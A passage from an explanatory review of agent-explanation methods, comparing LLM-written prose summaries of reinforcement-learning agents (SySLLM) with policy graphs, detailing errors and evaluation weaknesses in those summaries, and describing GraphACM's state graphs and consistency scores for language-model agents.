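The last step is a compromise because, as Admoni and colleagues found, summaries near the average tend to be general, while those further away contain details that apply only in particular situations. If the record is too long for the language model, the 2026 version splits it, summarises each part, and then summarises those summaries.

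The researchers tested the method on agents in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds with keys, doors and obstacles. The 2026 version adds Crafter, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft.

The researchers still had to choose a vocabulary in advance. They wrote the captioners' rules by hand, and the language model receives only what the captions contain. In one task, the summary correctly describes an agent that opens a red door before a blue one. If the captioner had left out the colours, the model could not have found this pattern. The prompt also directs the model's attention to certain topics, including keys, doors, obstacles and the agent's field of vision.

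The language model adds names for patterns that extend over many steps. It described one agent as following a "right-wall method", moving forward until it meets an obstacle and then turning. No predicate in CAPS could express this, because each applies to a single state.

It might be more reliable to have a language model suggest predicates and a program test them. In the merged node for holding item 4, the entropy of the four-item agent's actions is 1 bit. Adding the predicate "holds item 3" reduces it to 0, but adding "holds item 2" leaves it at 1 bit, so the program could reject "holds item 2". The program should run the test on new recordings to rule out chance patterns. The user would no longer have to think of every predicate, and the graph would keep its probabilities.

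### Errors in the SySLLM summaries

In *From Actions to Words*, graduate students with experience in reinforcement learning watched a two-minute video of each agent and wrote their own summaries. The researchers split all the summaries into points and gave full marks for a match and half marks for a partial one. On average, the method's summaries covered 84% of the students' points, and the students' judgements supported 84% of the method's points. The paper describes both scores as consistently above 80%, but coverage was 69% for one agent and support was 77% for another.

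The study's design may partly explain this agreement. The experts followed nearly the same instructions as the language model, so both looked for the same kinds of behaviour. The experts also judged points from the language model's summaries that they hadn't thought of themselves, and it is easy to accept a plausible statement after watching a two-minute video.

All the experts rejected the claim that an agent frequently checks for walls. The complete example summary that Admoni and colleagues publish contains other errors. It refers to 70 episodes, but the researchers recorded 50 for each agent. The language model may have taken the figure from the prompt, where 70 is the maximum number of steps in an episode. The summary also describes the agent as having a "limited perception range" and recommends a wider field of vision, although this agent could see every cell in the half of the grid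 in front of it. In the prompt, the researchers had asked the model to work out the field of vision and mentioned that the agent might see only part of the grid, which may have suggested the answer.

A more serious problem for a supervisor is that the summary gives no success rate, although the prompt included a request for success rates. The summary describes the agent as effective and reports no evidence that it ever gets stuck. But the agent failed in about 7% of the test episodes, so the 50 recorded ones probably included three or four failures.

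### What did the users gain?

The researchers compared the prose summaries with videos from HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a version of HIGHLIGHTS that avoids showing similar moments. Each participant watched a two-minute video of an agent and then rated both kinds of summary. The researchers kept the answers of 192 of the 200 participants, and 75.5% of those 192 preferred the text. But they had just watched a video of the agent, so a second one could add little, while the text offered something new.

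In another task, participants saw one kind of summary and picked the matching agent from three short videos. People did better than chance with both kinds, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the two for any of the three agents. For the short-sighted agent, those who had read the text were significantly more confident in their answers. People liked the text more, but there is no clear evidence that they understood the agents better.

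One participant wrote that the agent sometimes seemed to turn corners at random, and that the summary explained why. The language model received only captions of the agent's behaviour and had no access to its network, so any reason it gave was a guess. A reader can't distinguish such a guess from an observation. The study didn't include a policy graph, so it can't show whether people do better with prose or with a labelled graph.

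### What prose loses

Words such as "consistently" and "occasionally" are less exact than the numbers on a graph's arrows. If an agent makes the right choice 99% of the time, it gets through ten decisions without a mistake about 90% of the time. If it makes the right choice 95% of the time, it does so only about 60% of the time. "The agent usually chooses correctly" is true in both cases. A reader also can't use such words to calculate the probability of a route, work out how often the agent will return to the same place, or build a surrogate agent.

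Prose can also leave things out without the reader noticing. In the graph, by contrast, the probabilities on the arrows out of a node have to add up to 1, so a reader can tell if an outcome is missing.

One example is the summary of an agent that chooses its actions at random in Crafter. The published points describe a poor survival strategy, a failure to learn from past mistakes and "predictable behavior", but they don't mention that the choices are random. A graph of the same agent would show roughly equal probabilities for all the actions at every well-sampled node. The experts nevertheless gave this summary a support score of 93%, the highest of the eight. Many of its points describe the results correctly, since a random agent does craft badly and survive poorly. But someone who relied on the summary could look for a flaw in the agent's strategy, even though the agent has no strategy.

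### Graphs for language-model agents

Researchers have also begun to draw graphs of agents that are language models, which read each observation as text and write the next action. In *GraphACM*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) run such an agent ten times on the same task from the same starting point, merge equivalent states from the different runs into nodes, and draw an arrow for each action. In one household task, putting a saltshaker on a cabinet, 60 recorded actions produced a graph with 11 states.

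To measure uncertainty, GraphACM calculates the share of pairs of runs that took the same action at each node. At the start of the saltshaker task, five runs looked around and five went straight to a countertop. Of the 45 possible pairs, 20 agreed, which gives a score of 0.44. The method then combines the scores into one figure for the task, giving more weight to nodes that more runs visited.

This score helps predict whether the agent will succeed. Across three language models and three benchmarks, a successful task had a higher score than a failed one in about 81% of comparisons, versus 77% when the researchers asked the agent how confident it was. But agreement doesn't guarantee success. On WebShop, a shopping benchmark, agents sometimes failed the same way every time.

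GraphACM doesn't explain a policy to people. Each graph covers one task, its nodes have no labels for general readers, and Ma and colleagues didn't test whether anyone could use a graph to predict what an agent would do. However, GraphACM's states include what the agent has already done or learned, which the usual vocabularies leave out.

The researchers still had to define that record separately for each benchmark.

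| Benchmark | Present situation | History |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | Observation, location, held object, available commands | Objects the agent has moved |
| AppWorld (tasks in apps) | Successful calls that changed data | Requests for information that received an answer |
| WebShop (shopping) | Page, product, view, selected options | Product pages and sections the agent has opened |

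Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may suffer if these definitions merge different situations or separate equivalent ones. A node that only one run visits gets a score of zero, so too much detail can make a reliable agent look uncertain. Suppose that in two runs the agent looks up the same two facts in opposite orders and then acts identically. If the definition recorded the order, the runs would never share a node again, and the scores would not reflect their later agreement. If it left out the facts, the graph could merge situations where the agent has found the answer with ones where it is still looking.
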